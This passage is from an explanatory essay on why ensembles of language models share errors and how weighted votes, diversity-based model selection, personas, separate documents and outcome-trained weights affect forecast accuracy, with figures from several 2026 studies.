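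The simulated models had no shared errors, so this is a poor test of whether the rule can fix them. The researchers also estimated what each model would expect of the others from how often their answers had matched across many questions. Those figures measure how often two models agree in general, but they can't identify a particular question that is likely to fool most models. A more direct test would be to ask each model how it expects the others to answer a question like the one about Philadelphia.

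There is some evidence that models make this kind of mistake. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they tended to prefer popular options to correct ones. In one version of the test, 66% of their choices were popular but wrong. When the models knew the answer to a question but still got it wrong, they nearly always chose an option more popular than the right one. Correcting for this preference improved all 22 models, by up to 54 percentage points. This suggests that an operator who knows the direction of a shared error in advance can correct it within each model.

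Ai and colleagues had more success with weighted votes. If errors are independent and there are two options, the best weight for a model with accuracy $x$ is $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The four simulated models would get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. If they split two against two, the side with the best model would always win, but the other three models could outvote the best one if they all agreed.

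Accuracies are usually unknown, so the researchers estimated them from how often the models agreed. On three real datasets, using these estimates to weight four models' votes raised the accuracy of the combined vote by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions where at least two of the four had chosen the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17% to 25%. But models with the same misconceptions also agree often, so this method can make them look more accurate than they are.

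### Choosing members whose errors differ

An operator can also choose which models to include. The rule that Turkmen and colleagues use starts with the most informative model and keeps adding the one that tells the operator most about the right answer, given the answers it already has. In symbols, if $Y$ is the right answer and $X_S$ the answers of the models chosen so far, the next model $j$ is the one with the largest

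$$I(Y; X_j \mid X_S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A copy of a model already in the group scores zero however accurate it is, and so does a model that guesses at random.

On medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The method picked two OpenAI models and one from each of three other developers, while the first four models chosen by accuracy were all from OpenAI. A third method, which penalised similarity more crudely, had an error rate that levelled off at about 17.3%. It picked GPT-4.1-nano as its third model even though that model ranked eleventh of twelve for accuracy.

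The improvement is small for a method that requires running five models. In one run, the best model alone was wrong 16.9% of the time. Adding the next four most accurate models gained almost nothing, and choosing the models more carefully gained about half a percentage point. The method also needs thousands of questions with known answers. All twelve models together can produce 4,096 patterns of yes-or-no answers, too many to estimate reliably from the available data, and the full group did worse than a smaller one.

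In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) look for differences between models without using correct answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compress together. A compression program shortens text by reusing patterns. If two responses take up 1,000 and 1,200 bytes when compressed separately and 1,900 when compressed together, their distance is (1,900 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.75. Two responses with more patterns in common would have a smaller distance. The researchers then removed the part of the distance they could predict from the same responses with their bytes shuffled, which leaves differences in how the text is ordered.

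Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for ability and for similarity of meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, so the measure explains about 5% of the variation. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. They gave only slightly more correct answers, because a group gave no answer unless at least three members agreed. The reduction in wrong answers is useful if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

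These results support choosing different models when their accuracy is similar, but not giving up much accuracy for diversity. The crude similarity penalty on the medical questions shows the risk of doing so.

### Different personas or different documents

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than adding models. In the *Nous* study, Qian built profiles of 100 Polymarket traders from their past trades, covering traits such as how often they bet against the crowd. Qian could match a profile from one part of a trader's history to the right trader 17–22% of the time, compared with 1% by chance, which suggests that the profiles captured real differences between traders.

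Qian then wrote the profiles into prompts for AI forecasters. Their forecasts became very slightly more varied, but their errors were no less correlated and their combined Brier score did not improve. Raising the temperature did not help either.

The failure may be due more to the prompts than to the idea of giving traders different profiles. The program that turned profiles into instructions gave every trader instructions with nearly the same meaning, even when Qian deliberately varied the profiles. In the markets of Begin and colleagues, however, roles such as sceptic and domain expert did lower error correlation. Qian also cites work by Upravitelev and colleagues on interpreting narratives, in which personas made individual models less accurate but their errors less alike, so voting helped more.

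A persona can change how an agent reads the evidence, but the agent could learn of the drug's liver problem only from another document, such as a memo from the regulator. Galanis's markets are the most relevant evidence, since copies of one model combined separate facts in them. But they had no comparison group in which every copy had the same facts, so they don't show how much the separate facts improved the result.

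When agents hold different documents, the rule for combining their forecasts must also let one agent's discovery change the result substantially. If nine agents forecast 0.70 and a tenth, the only one with a relevant memo, forecasts 0.05, the average is still 0.635. Pivoting moves it only to 0.57 if all ten expect the others to forecast 0.70. Showing the memo to every agent, or giving one agent all the documents, would work better. Keeping documents separate makes sense mainly when there are too many for one agent to read well, or when their owners won't share them.

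### Learning from outcomes

Resolved questions can reveal errors that all the agents share. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, without web access, for probabilities on questions from Manifold. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Douven then used 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each model. The weighted forecast scored 0.241 on the 94 later questions.

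Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors. Models with less correlated errors tended to get larger weights, while accuracy made little difference, although with 15 models this pattern could be chance. Much of the gain probably came from making the forecasts less confident. A formula using just two of the models scored 0.243, and it can only produce probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. (Douven derived it partly from the same questions, so that score may be flattering.)

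The learned weights reduced confidence, but they also helped distinguish true statements from false ones. Given one statement that turned out true and one that turned out false, the weighted forecast gave the true one a higher probability 63% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance.

Learning from outcomes corrects only errors that recur, such as overconfidence or a steady lean towards "Yes". A mistaken belief about one drug may affect only one forecast, so there may be no later forecast to correct. Manrique and colleagues conclude from their legal questions that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models sources to consult.

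If none of the ten agents has seen the liver data, each will forecast 0.70 and correctly expect the others to do the same. Pivoting will leave the forecast at 0.70, and no answer will be surprisingly popular. Someone has to find the data, or wait for the regulator's decision.
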